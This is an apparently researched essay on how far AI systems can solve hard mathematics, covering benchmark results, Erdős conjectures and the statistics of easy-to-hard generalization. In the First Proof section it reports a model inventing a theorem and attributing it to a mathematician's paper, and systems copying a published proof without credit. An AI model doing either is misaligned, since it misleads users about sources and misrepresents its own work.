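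OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to many of its problems, which raises the suspicion that its models trained on them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a result that counts against this: GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had never seen and 25% of those it had seen.

The saturation of Tier 4 is weaker evidence about new ideas than its reputation suggests. People had already solved each problem before a model tried it, and a correct final answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Deep Think solved one Tier 4 problem, by Jonathan Novak, that no other developer's model had solved. Novak said it belongs to a large class of problems from random matrix theory that can all be solved with essentially the same argument.

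### Contest problems that held out

Contest problems need less background, so they should give a clearer view of creativity. Epoch AI put problems from several contests on one scale by combining a general rating of competitions with an olympiad coach's ratings of individual problems. The easiest AIME problems get a 2 and the hardest olympiad problems a 9. In August 2025, public models solved over 95% of problems up to level 5. At level 6, GPT-5 solved 69%, but it solved every problem at least once in four tries, so it could solve them all, but not reliably. Experimental models solved all the level 7 and 8 problems in the 2025 IMO. No language model had solved any of the three level 9 problems, one of which was Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO.

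Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 × 2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. A clever pattern takes only 2,112 tiles, but the simpler approach of leaving a diagonal uncovered looks hard to improve on, even though it takes 4,048.

A problem from the 2024 IMO sets a similar trap. Turbo the snail has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. When Turbo meets a monster he has to start again, but he remembers where it was. Trying one column after another could take 2,023 attempts, yet three are enough. On the first, Turbo walks along the second row until he finds its monster. He now knows that the rest of that monster's column is safe, so he only has to get past the monster and into the column below it. If there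 are columns on both sides, he can go round by the left or the right. Each route has one risky square, and both squares are in the third row, which has only one monster, so at least one route works. (A monster in an edge column needs a further trick.)

In ten tries, Deep Think answered 2,022 four times and 3 four times, but the strategy it gave for 3 doesn't work. Both problems have an obvious answer that looks optimal but isn't. A solver that tries to prove it optimal will fail however carefully it works, much like the people who looked for a way to trisect every angle with compass and straightedge.

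Deep Think also failed all ten tries at another 2024 problem, at level 9, about functions that satisfy an unusual equation. Google's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the formal language Lean, had solved it in 2024. Google DeepMind said then that AlphaProof had practised during the contest on variations it generated of the contest problems. This is the clearest link between generated problems and success on an exceptionally hard contest problem. But AlphaProof derived the variations from the target problem, so they are quite different from problems made harder by increasing a parameter. According to Epoch AI, a Google representative has also said that AlphaProof generated training data for Deep Think, but that evidently wasn't enough for Deep Think to solve this problem.

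These contest results all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and three problems are a very small sample for judging a whole level of difficulty.

### Research problems with short proofs

The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians encountered in their own research and have solved but not published. Anyone could submit solutions to the first batch, in February 2026. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that people chose some of the company's entries as the best of a few attempts. The organisers therefore ran the models on the second batch themselves, allowed no human help, and had about 30 experts grade the proofs without knowing which system wrote them.

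*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second batch of ten problems, chosen to favour ideas over length. The organisers asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight and have a proof of at most eight pages, and they checked that several strong models couldn't solve them in half an hour. Even so, at least one of four systems produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten.

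The systems did best on problems that resembled published work. Richard Schwartz, who contributed Problem 2, had already published a solution to a similar problem. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting his proof, in places line by line, and none properly credited him.

Problem 5 concerns an equation for a quantity under constant random disturbance, and asks for a proof that the quantity settles into a single long-run statistical pattern. ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that mainly calls ChatGPT 5.5 Pro many times, found a proof that takes a different route from the human one. Its main tool is a known result, Khoa Lê's stochastic sewing lemma, which the human proof uses in another way. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own failed because it cited a theorem as covering every starting point when the theorem covers only almost every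 one. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $313 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's cost $11, so the extra computation may explain why ProofCouncil succeeded.

ProofCouncil spent $951 on Problem 4, in metric geometry, more than on any other problem, but the extra computation was not enough to solve it. A referee wrote that the attempt had some of the ideas in the solution by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, "but not the most novel idea". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem equivalent to the problem and attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers. Abouzaid and colleagues noticed a milder form of this elsewhere, in solutions that worked through the routine parts in detail but passed quickly over the hardest step. This pattern suggests that the hardest step is not just a longer version of the routine ones.

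Results have since improved. First Proof (2026) reports that in the third batch, which allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Together, the systems tested solved all ten. Current systems can therefore often find ideas that fit into a short proof, at least when someone has already found them. ProofCouncil, which now uses Astra, again cost much more, at $1,888 compared with $36 for Astra alone.

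### Five Erdős problems

The strongest evidence comes from problems that nobody had solved. Paul Erdős left hundreds of mathematical questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 open conjectures that Bloom chose and considered important and difficult. He expected that a solution to any of them would probably contain important new ideas. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a program can check the proof even though nobody knew the answer.

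Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Astra also disproved a third in that run, but exceeded the limit at $405. With further attempts and larger budgets, it solved five in all.

| Problem | What mathematicians had before | Astra's solution | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
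| 1: sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Open since 1931, with partial results | Disproof by a construction from linear algebra | 2 of 4 |
| 74: infinite graphs in which every finite part is close to two-colourable | A suspicion that the opposite was true | Elementary induction | 6 of 6 |
| 126: primes that divide sums of pairs from a set | A much weaker bound from 1934 | Short elementary proofs | 4 of 4 |
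| 548: trees inside graphs | Many special cases since 1962 | A short counting argument | 1 of 3 |
| 571: how many connections a graph can have without containing a given smaller graph | Many special cases | A difficult proof whose relation to earlier work is unclear | 1 of 3 |

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, is the best example of a problem whose solution was hard to find but isn't long. A graph is a set of points with connections between some of them, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture says that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 connections contains every tree with k points. The case k = 3 is easy because the only tree is a path through three points. More than n/2 connections can't all join separate pairs of points, so two of them share a point and form the path. A weaker version, which requires twice as many connections, is also easy to prove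 for every k, but the full conjecture had been open since 1962.

Astra's proof puts the n points in every possible order and counts the cases in which the first point has a connection to the j-th, for every j. If the graph has m connections, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! such cases. An inductive argument shows that the number is also at most

C(T) + (k − 2)n!

where C(T) counts the cases in which the first j points contain the tree T, starting from the first point. If the graph doesn't contain T, then C(T) = 0. So 2m(n − 1)! is at most (k − 2)n!, which means that m is at most (k − 2)n/2. Any graph with more connections must therefore contain T.

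The proof counts the same thing in two ways, a standard technique in combinatorics, but mathematicians had missed what to count. Finding that seems closer to having a new idea than to doing more of the same work, although it isn't a new concept. Astra found the proof in one of three attempts, after 20 hours, so the search took much longer than the proof would suggest.

Problem 1 was hard for a different reason. The conjecture was false, so anyone who tried to prove it was bound to fail. No two subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} have the same sum. The same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest member of any set of n positive integers with this property must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best previous construction got the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra showed that it can be arbitrarily small, using a sequence of matrices whose determinants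 shrink towards zero. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Bloom found the argument more natural when he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points. A model can easily try both to prove and to disprove a statement, which may help with problems where people have settled on the wrong answer.

In hindsight, mathematicians seem to have overestimated the difficulty of Problem 126. Erdős and Turán showed that if you add pairs of numbers from a set of size n, the sums have at least about log n different prime factors between them. Astra raised this lower bound to about the square root of n. For a set of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, the bound rises from roughly 14 to 1,000. Astra found three distinct proofs, all short and elementary.

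Adamczewski and Bloom warn that mathematicians haven't yet properly digested any of the five solutions. They also say that novelty is hard to judge, because even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

### An import from number theory

Bloom had earlier singled out another Erdős problem as a turning point for AI in mathematics. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. Bloom says in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that the counterexample brought deep results from class field theory, a part of number theory, into combinatorics.

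The solver needed to know two specialised fields and to see that one could help with the other. Few people can do that, but a language model has been trained on text about both. This supports the view that wide knowledge matters, but gives little support to constructed difficulty, because a longer chain of school problems doesn't teach class field theory.

The length of the proof also depends on which results its reader already accepts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the original at 18 pages and a later Lean version at 1.2 million lines of code. Most of the difference comes from a deep theorem that the original cites. Lean's library didn't contain that theorem, so the formal version had to include a full proof of it.

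Mathematicians disagree somewhat about how new such work is. *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Martin Hairer, who won the Fields Medal in 2014, said in February 2026 that he hadn't seen a plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept. After the unit distance result, Bloom wrote that AI had so far made progress with existing ideas, "often in creative and unexpected ways". He compares existing mathematics to a spiky shape and says that AI has been good at filling the gaps between the spikes, but that it's still an open question whether AI can extend the shape. Daniel Litt, another member of the same board, says that AI systems are starting to do interesting new mathematics, but he thinks some of the open problems Epoch collected may already have solutions implicit in the literature.

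Bloom and Litt wrote before Astra's five solutions, which complicate Bloom's account. The Erdős–Sós proof doesn't obviously use anything from another field. But none of the five has yet given mathematicians a new concept to use elsewhere, and it may take years to find out whether one will.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

The largest set of results is also the hardest to assess. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems. OpenAI says it fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% have a complete Lean proof. However, when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal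 for research mathematics.

The release did at least include the number of problems attempted, about 4,000. If the claims hold, the model fully solved about 6% of them. In an earlier announcement, in August, OpenAI presented solutions to ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade, at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

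Dan Romik, writing in the same commentary as Bloom and Litt, expected AI breakthroughs over the following year to lean heavily towards counterexamples and other rare objects, which are hard to find but often easy to check. One example is the explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions that Levent Alpöge presented in July 2026 and said he had found with Claude Fable 5. Yet only 78 of the 372 October results are counterexamples, and three of Astra's five Erdős solutions are proofs. AI systems are evidently not limited to problems where they can search for an object and test it.

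None of this shows whether training on generated problems contributed. Epoch AI says that the companies behind the most impressive results have disclosed little about how they obtained them. Only ten of OpenAI's October proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, which describe how the model worked on a problem but not how OpenAI trained it. AlphaGeometry, which learned olympiad geometry entirely from generated theorems, is still much better documented than any of the solved research problems.

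### The problems still unsolved

The solved problems are not a fair sample of frontier problems, partly because of how people test for solutions. First Proof accepts only problems with short human proofs, so it can't show whether models would fail on problems with longer proofs. FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch benchmark, accepts only problems whose answer is an object that a program can check, such as a graph or a polynomial. FrontierMath Erdős requires a Lean proof, which favours elementary arguments over ones that rely on advanced theorems missing from Lean's library. This may partly explain why several of Astra's solutions are elementary. If Astra found a proof like the one for the unit distance problem, it could easily run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

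People also tend to change their minds about how hard a problem was once they have seen the answer. Bloom admits that mathematicians have often misjudged difficulty in this way, usually because a simple proof turned up. This makes it too easy to say that AI has solved only problems that never needed a new idea. Bloom's choice of 68 conjectures is valuable because he made it in advance. Some of those that were solved had short, elementary solutions, so either a leading expert can't reliably tell beforehand which problems need new ideas, or an elementary argument can contain a new idea.

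Most of the list is still unsolved. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, about three for each, and all of them failed. If each attempt had the one-in-three chance of success that Astra seems to have had with the Erdős–Sós conjecture, Astra should have solved about 40 of the 56. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 172 straight failures would be unlikely unless that chance was below about 2%. The two problems that Astra solved every time each had at least three distinct solutions, which may have made them easier. Nobody knows how many solutions the remaining problems have, or whether the shortest solutions use anything mathematicians already know.

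## Does success across generated levels predict success on natural hard problems?

A researcher can't usefully test a new training method on the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra failed to resolve, because a good method and a bad one would probably both score zero. Generated problems can be made easy enough for methods to get different scores, so researchers often compare methods on those. The comparison is useful only if the method that generalizes better from easy generated problems to hard ones also does better on natural hard problems.

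### What the claim says

A method here means everything the researcher decides about training, such as the algorithm, the order of the problems and what earns a reward. Suppose two copies of one model train on easy generated problems with the same amount of computation but different methods. The claim is that the copy that then scores higher on hard generated problems will probably also score higher on hard natural ones.

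Researchers can measure N by testing the same two trained models on the natural problems, as Motwani and colleagues did with AIME. They can also train fresh copies by each method on easy natural problems and test those on hard ones. Someone choosing a method for real research would care more about the second measurement, since they would apply the method to whatever solved problems they had. The two measurements could disagree, because a good way of ordering problems might work on any material even if training on mazes doesn't improve a model's number theory.

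It is much easier to show a different claim, that models which do well on generated problems also do well on natural ones. In this invented example, researchers apply both methods to three starting models.

| Starting model | Method | Hard generated problems solved (%) | Hard natural problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | A | 30 | 5 |
| Small | B | 20 | 10 |
| Medium | A | 60 | 25 |
| Medium | B | 50 | 30 |
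| Large | A | 90 | 55 |
| Large | B | 80 | 60 |

Across the six trained models, scores on generated and natural problems have a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation is high only because larger models do better on both kinds of problem. In all three comparisons between methods, method A scores higher on generated problems but lower on natural ones. Someone could therefore safely use the generated scores to choose between models, but using them to choose between methods would lead to the wrong choice every time.

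### Why benchmark scores rise together

Real benchmarks correlate with each other about as strongly as the columns in that table do. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

Factor analysis and the related principal component analysis look for a few underlying quantities that would account for most of the variation in a table of scores. Several studies have found that a single quantity does so. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts that quantity's share of the variation at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% that psychologists typically attribute to general intelligence in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156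 models on ten benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the idea in a statistical model, similar to item response theory, that places the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses that statistical model.

The size of the shared factor depends on which tests are included. The 90% comes from five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and short programs. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which also covers vision and computer use, the main component accounts for only about half of the variation. Many models lacked scores on some tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have made the scores look more alike than they are. Some studies find several factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes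 an analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) mentions an analysis that found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

FrontierMath Tier 4 fits the shared component less well than most prominent benchmarks. Its weight was 0.19, the lowest of the twelve that Epoch AI lists, while GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had 0.30. Very hard problems might require abilities that the shared component doesn't capture, but the low weight could also arise because most models at the time scored close to zero on Tier 4, leaving too little variation for a strong correlation with other benchmarks.

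The shared factor, however large, leaves the question about methods unanswered because these analyses compare finished models that differ in size, age and training data all at once. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates will show higher correlations. Its data for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and the newer model would outscore the older one on almost any test.

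The scores could also rise together without any skill carrying over from one test to another. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where a single ability governs performance on all tasks, with a "contingent" world, where developers improve each ability separately but work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. In the contingent world, a method that made a model better at large puzzles would not improve its mathematics, even though the models with the best puzzle scores would still be the best at mathematics.

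Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world, where a model's strengths depend on what its developer focuses on, in a second, weaker component of benchmark scores. Models that scored high on this component were good at agentic tasks such as operating computers but relatively weak at vision and FrontierMath Tier 4. The top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the benefit apparently didn't extend fully to advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this evidence weak because the component was only borderline significant.

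### Ten easy examples in a prompt

Hase and colleagues measured generalization from easy to hard natural questions, and defined "hard" more carefully than most studies of generated problems do. They used seven measures of difficulty: school or college level, expert rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how badly a group of smaller models did. Accuracy generally fell as difficulty rose on each measure. But the measures agreed only weakly about which questions were hard, so a result for one measure may not hold for another.

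The researchers compared three versions of Llama 2 70B, a large open model from 2023. One saw no examples, one saw easy examples and one saw hard ones, and all three then answered hard questions. Hase and colleagues calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones gave:

(E − U) / (H − U)

where E, H and U are the scores with easy examples, hard examples and none. If the model scored 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples would have recovered 80% of the gap.

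| Questions | Measure of difficulty | Gap recovered (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | School grade | 96 | 86 to 106 |
| School science (ARC) | Expert rating | 98 | 62 to 134 |
| School science (ARC) | Type of thinking | 100 | 80 to 120 |
| Science and mathematics (MMLU) | High school or college | 97 | 38 to 156 |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | Reasoning steps | 72 | −21 to 165 |
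| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Reasoning steps | 79 | 19 to 139 |

The paper emphasises that the model recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. The evidence is convincing for school science, but the intervals are very wide when difficulty is measured by the number of reasoning steps, the measure closest to what a generator controls. For StrategyQA, the data are compatible with easy examples giving no benefit. The recovered share also fell when the examples were much easier than the test. On college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

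In these tests the model saw only eight or ten examples, all in its prompt. Hase and colleagues think such examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and they don't claim it learned new skills. This makes the result less relevant to frontier problems, where the knowledge may not exist yet. Kordi and colleagues later fine-tuned models on narrower bands of difficulty and found that the gains often faded as the difficulty of the test moved away from that of the training data.

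Another of the paper's tables compares prompting with fine-tuning, although its training examples came from all levels of difficulty. On GSM8K, prompting with eight worked examples gave 56.2%, and fine-tuning on 160 examples gave 52.6%. On StrategyQA, fine-tuning did better, with 75.1% against 72.9% for prompting. Because the better method differs between these two natural tests, no single ranking from a generated test can match both.

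### Training a judge on easy problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun and colleagues started from the idea that judging a solution is easier than producing one. They gave the models solutions to MATH competition problems at levels 1 to 3, but only the questions at levels 4 and 5. Using the easy levels, they trained a *generator* to write solutions and an *evaluator* to judge whether each step of a solution was right. The evaluator could then judge attempts at the level 4 and 5 problems.

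Going without the hard solutions lowered the generators' accuracy only slightly, by at most 3.2 percentage points (from 35.4% to 32.2% on MATH-500). The simplest way to choose among a generator's many attempts at a problem is to take the most common answer. Sun and colleagues instead weighted each attempt's vote by the evaluator's score, and the advantage over a simple majority was larger at the hard levels, 4 and 5. They concluded that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than generators do.

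That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The advantage might be larger on hard problems because the majority answer is right less often there. A more direct test would be to train one evaluator on easy problems and another on all levels, then measure how much worse the first performs. Results on programming problems were mixed. An evaluator trained on introductory problems chose among 16 attempts by a 34-billion-parameter model. The average share of tests passed by its chosen programs rose from 14.5% to 25.8% on interview-level problems and from 4.4% to 10.0% on competition problems, but only three of the 100 competition programs passed every test.

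Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator to give rewards in reinforcement learning. ReST, DPO and PPO in the table are algorithms that improve a model using scores of its own attempts. All six versions are based on the same fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters.

| Further training | Levels 1–3 solved (%) | Levels 4–5 solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| ReST on easy problems | 50.4 | 14.5 |
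| PPO on easy problems | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| DPO on easy problems, with the evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| DPO on all problems, with the evaluator | 49.6 | 10.7 |
| PPO on all problems, with the evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 |

The best versions gained 9.7 points on the easy levels but only 1.1, or about three problems, on the hard ones. Using the evaluator's rewards on hard problems worked well with PPO but badly with DPO, so the evaluator's value depends on the rest of the method. These levels are also no longer hard. The small reasoning model in *R-HORIZON* solved 93.6% of MATH-500 before its extra training.

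The table has some evidence that results on easier problems predict results on hard ones. The five trained versions ranked in the same order on the easy levels as on the hard ones, with the same two tied for first. The rankings agreed less when training started from a model fine-tuned on other data. In that case, DPO beat ReST by nearly nine points on the easy levels but lost to it by less than half a point on the hard ones. In both cases, the easy problems were natural ones from the same collection as the hard ones. A generated test would have to predict results on hard problems that it has less in common with.

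### Two studies of ordering problems from easy to hard

Conclusions about a method can change even from one generated task to another. Motwani and colleagues found it essential to train on short chains before long ones. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found that this kind of ordering had no consistent benefit over a random mixture of levels.

They used three tasks. In the first, each sentence adds one step of arithmetic. For example, Alexander has 20 litres of milk, 16 more than Matthew has. Olivia has 19 more than Matthew, and so on to the last person. In the second, several people each own some vases, and the solver adds them all up. The third is knights and knaves puzzles. The table compares the first task with Motwani and colleagues' chains of GSM8K questions.

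| | Motwani and colleagues | Mordig and colleagues, chained arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen-2.5-3B for the comparison of orderings | Several, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models |
| One link in the chain | A whole word problem | Usually one addition or subtraction |
| Lengths in training | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Different problems at each length | 200 | 4,096 |
| Training steps | 1,000 | About 190 |
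| Chains of five solved before training | 3.6% | 39% to 98%, depending on the model |
| Random mixture, after training | 0.0% on chains of five | 27% on chains of 11 to 18 (Llama-3.2-1B) |
| Easy to hard, after training | 9.8% on chains of five | 28% on chains of 11 to 18 (Llama-3.2-1B) |

The number of steps is only a rough measure of the budget, because the studies may have used different numbers of attempts at each step. Still, the starting scores suggest an explanation. Motwani and colleagues' model rarely earned a reward on long chains at first, whereas Mordig and colleagues' models could already solve many chains of five, so they could learn at every level from the start.

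But this can't be the whole explanation, because ordering made no difference in a case where rewards were just as scarce. Before training, Llama-3.2-1B could add up the vases of ten people only 4% of the time. After training, it succeeded 94% of the time, whether the problems were mixed at random or ordered from easy to hard. It could presumably learn to add from the short lists in the mixture and apply that to the long ones. Motwani and colleagues' mixture also contained easy problems, yet their model was much worse at pairs after training than before. That looks more like a training run that went wrong than a simple shortage of rewards.

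The effect of supervised fine-tuning also varied by task. Mordig and colleagues found that fine-tuning on worked solutions helped substantially with the chained arithmetic. On the other two tasks, it sometimes left a model worse at the harder levels than it had been without training. Reinforcement learning generally helped if the model already had some ability. A researcher's advice on using fine-tuning to reach harder problems could therefore depend on whether they tested it only on the chained arithmetic or only on the vases. Mordig and colleagues note that they tested only medium-sized models, with a fixed budget and schedules set in advance. A schedule that adapts to the model's progress might do better.

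### Five methods, ranked twice

Suppose a team ranks five training methods on a generated test and then on a natural set, with 1 as the best.

| Method | Rank on the generated test | Rank on the natural set | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

For n methods, the Spearman rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

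which here is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. That sounds encouraging. Of the ten possible pairs of methods, seven come out in the same order on both tests.

Five methods are far too few to learn much from this, though. They can be ranked in 120 ways, all equally likely if the generated test had no bearing on the natural one. Of these, 21 would give a correlation of 0.6 or more and another 21 would give −0.6 or less, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, 35% of the time. Only complete agreement or complete reversal would pass the usual 5% threshold.

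### Trying this on published scores

Two of the studies of chained problems published enough scores for a rough version of this test. Both scored their trained models on a generated test and several natural ones. Motwani and colleagues have five model versions to rank, one from ordinary GSM8K training and four from the later stages of their curriculum. *R-HORIZON* has four, trained on single competition problems, pairs, chains of four and a mixture. The table shows the rank correlation between scores on each study's longest informative chains and scores on the natural tests.

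| Study | Generated test | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | Chains of five | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | not tested |
| *R-HORIZON* | Chains of eight | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

The correlations are positive in one study and zero or negative in the other. Motwani and colleagues' versions are mostly successive stages of one training run, so the later ones had trained for longer. If more training improves a model at everything, it will produce a positive correlation whether or not long chains resemble competition problems. The four *R-HORIZON* versions are a fairer comparison because each was trained with a different recipe. Their ranking on AMC 2023 was the exact reverse of their ranking on chains of eight. But two rankings of four recipes would be identical or exactly reversed about 8% of the time by chance, and their scores on the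 natural problems were only a few points apart.

Neither team set out to test whether generated problems can rank methods. Motwani and colleagues' main results omit the most useful comparison, the AIME and MATH-500 scores for the models trained on a random mixture or on long chains alone. Both models did badly on chains of five, so if they had also done worst on the natural problems, that would have been some evidence that the generated test can identify bad methods.

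### What an informative study would need

Most obviously, a team would need to test more methods. With 12, an observed correlation of 0.6 would pass the 5% threshold, but the true value could still lie between about 0 and 0.9. A team would need about 20 methods to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6. With 30, the range around an observed 0.6 would narrow to roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The methods also have to differ in substance, because twenty settings of one learning rate would provide much less evidence than twenty algorithms, reward rules and orderings.

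Each ranking also has to be reliable. If two methods each solve about half of a 30-problem test and their results are independent, their scores would have to differ by about 25 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. On 500 problems, a difference of about 6 points would be enough. Giving both methods the same problems usually narrows these margins, but AIME alone is still far too small. Random variation between training runs also matters. If rerunning all the methods with different random seeds gave scores that correlated at only 0.7 with the first set, on both the generated and the natural tests, even a perfect relationship between the tests would appear as a correlation of about 0.7.

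The study should vary length, instance size and distractors separately, since one may predict natural results where another doesn't. It should add a fourth set like OMEGA's transformative problems, where the familiar method fails. Each source of difficulty would need at least two unrelated tasks, because Mordig and colleagues' results differed between the chained arithmetic and the vases. Three natural sets from different fields, such as competition mathematics, programming and science, would be a sensible minimum, with problems written after the starting models' training cutoff. Comparing the four sources of difficulty with the three natural sets gives 12 correlations. If none of the relationships were real and the results were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one correlation would pass the 5% significance threshold. The team should therefore say in advance which correlations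 it expects to be strong.

The natural sets also need to be compared with each other, because a correlation of 0.5 between a generated test and each natural set might otherwise look like a failure. If methods' scores in competition mathematics and programming also correlate at only 0.5, the generated test predicts success in each field about as well as a natural test from the other field does.

Within each comparison, the team would have to give every method the same starting model, amount of computation, number of different training problems, limit on answer length and number of attempts. The jump in difficulty from easy to hard problems should also be about the same size for generated and natural problems. If the starting model solves 60% of the easy generated problems and 10% of the hard ones, it should solve similar shares of the easy and hard natural problems. Otherwise a method might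 appear to fail on natural problems only because the jump was larger. The team would then need to repeat the whole study with a starting model from another family, because Qwen models can improve even with random rewards.

Testing twenty methods on four sources of difficulty with three random seeds would take 240 training runs on generated problems, or 480 with two tasks for each source. Training afresh on three natural sets would add another 180. That is a lot for one team, but it would be feasible at the scale Mordig and colleagues used, with models as small as 0.6 billion parameters and fewer than 200 training steps per run. Showing that the answer also holds for the largest models would be harder. SAT researchers could compare solvers on random and industrial formulas for years partly because running a solver takes so little compute.

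Even a study like this would be limited to natural problems that some of the methods can solve. Astra has solved five of Bloom's 68 conjectures, and a weaker model would probably solve none, so nearly all of twenty methods would tie at zero. The team would have to use problems just hard enough to separate the methods, then assume that the ranking holds for harder ones. That would still be a prediction from easier problems to harder ones, although both sets would be natural.
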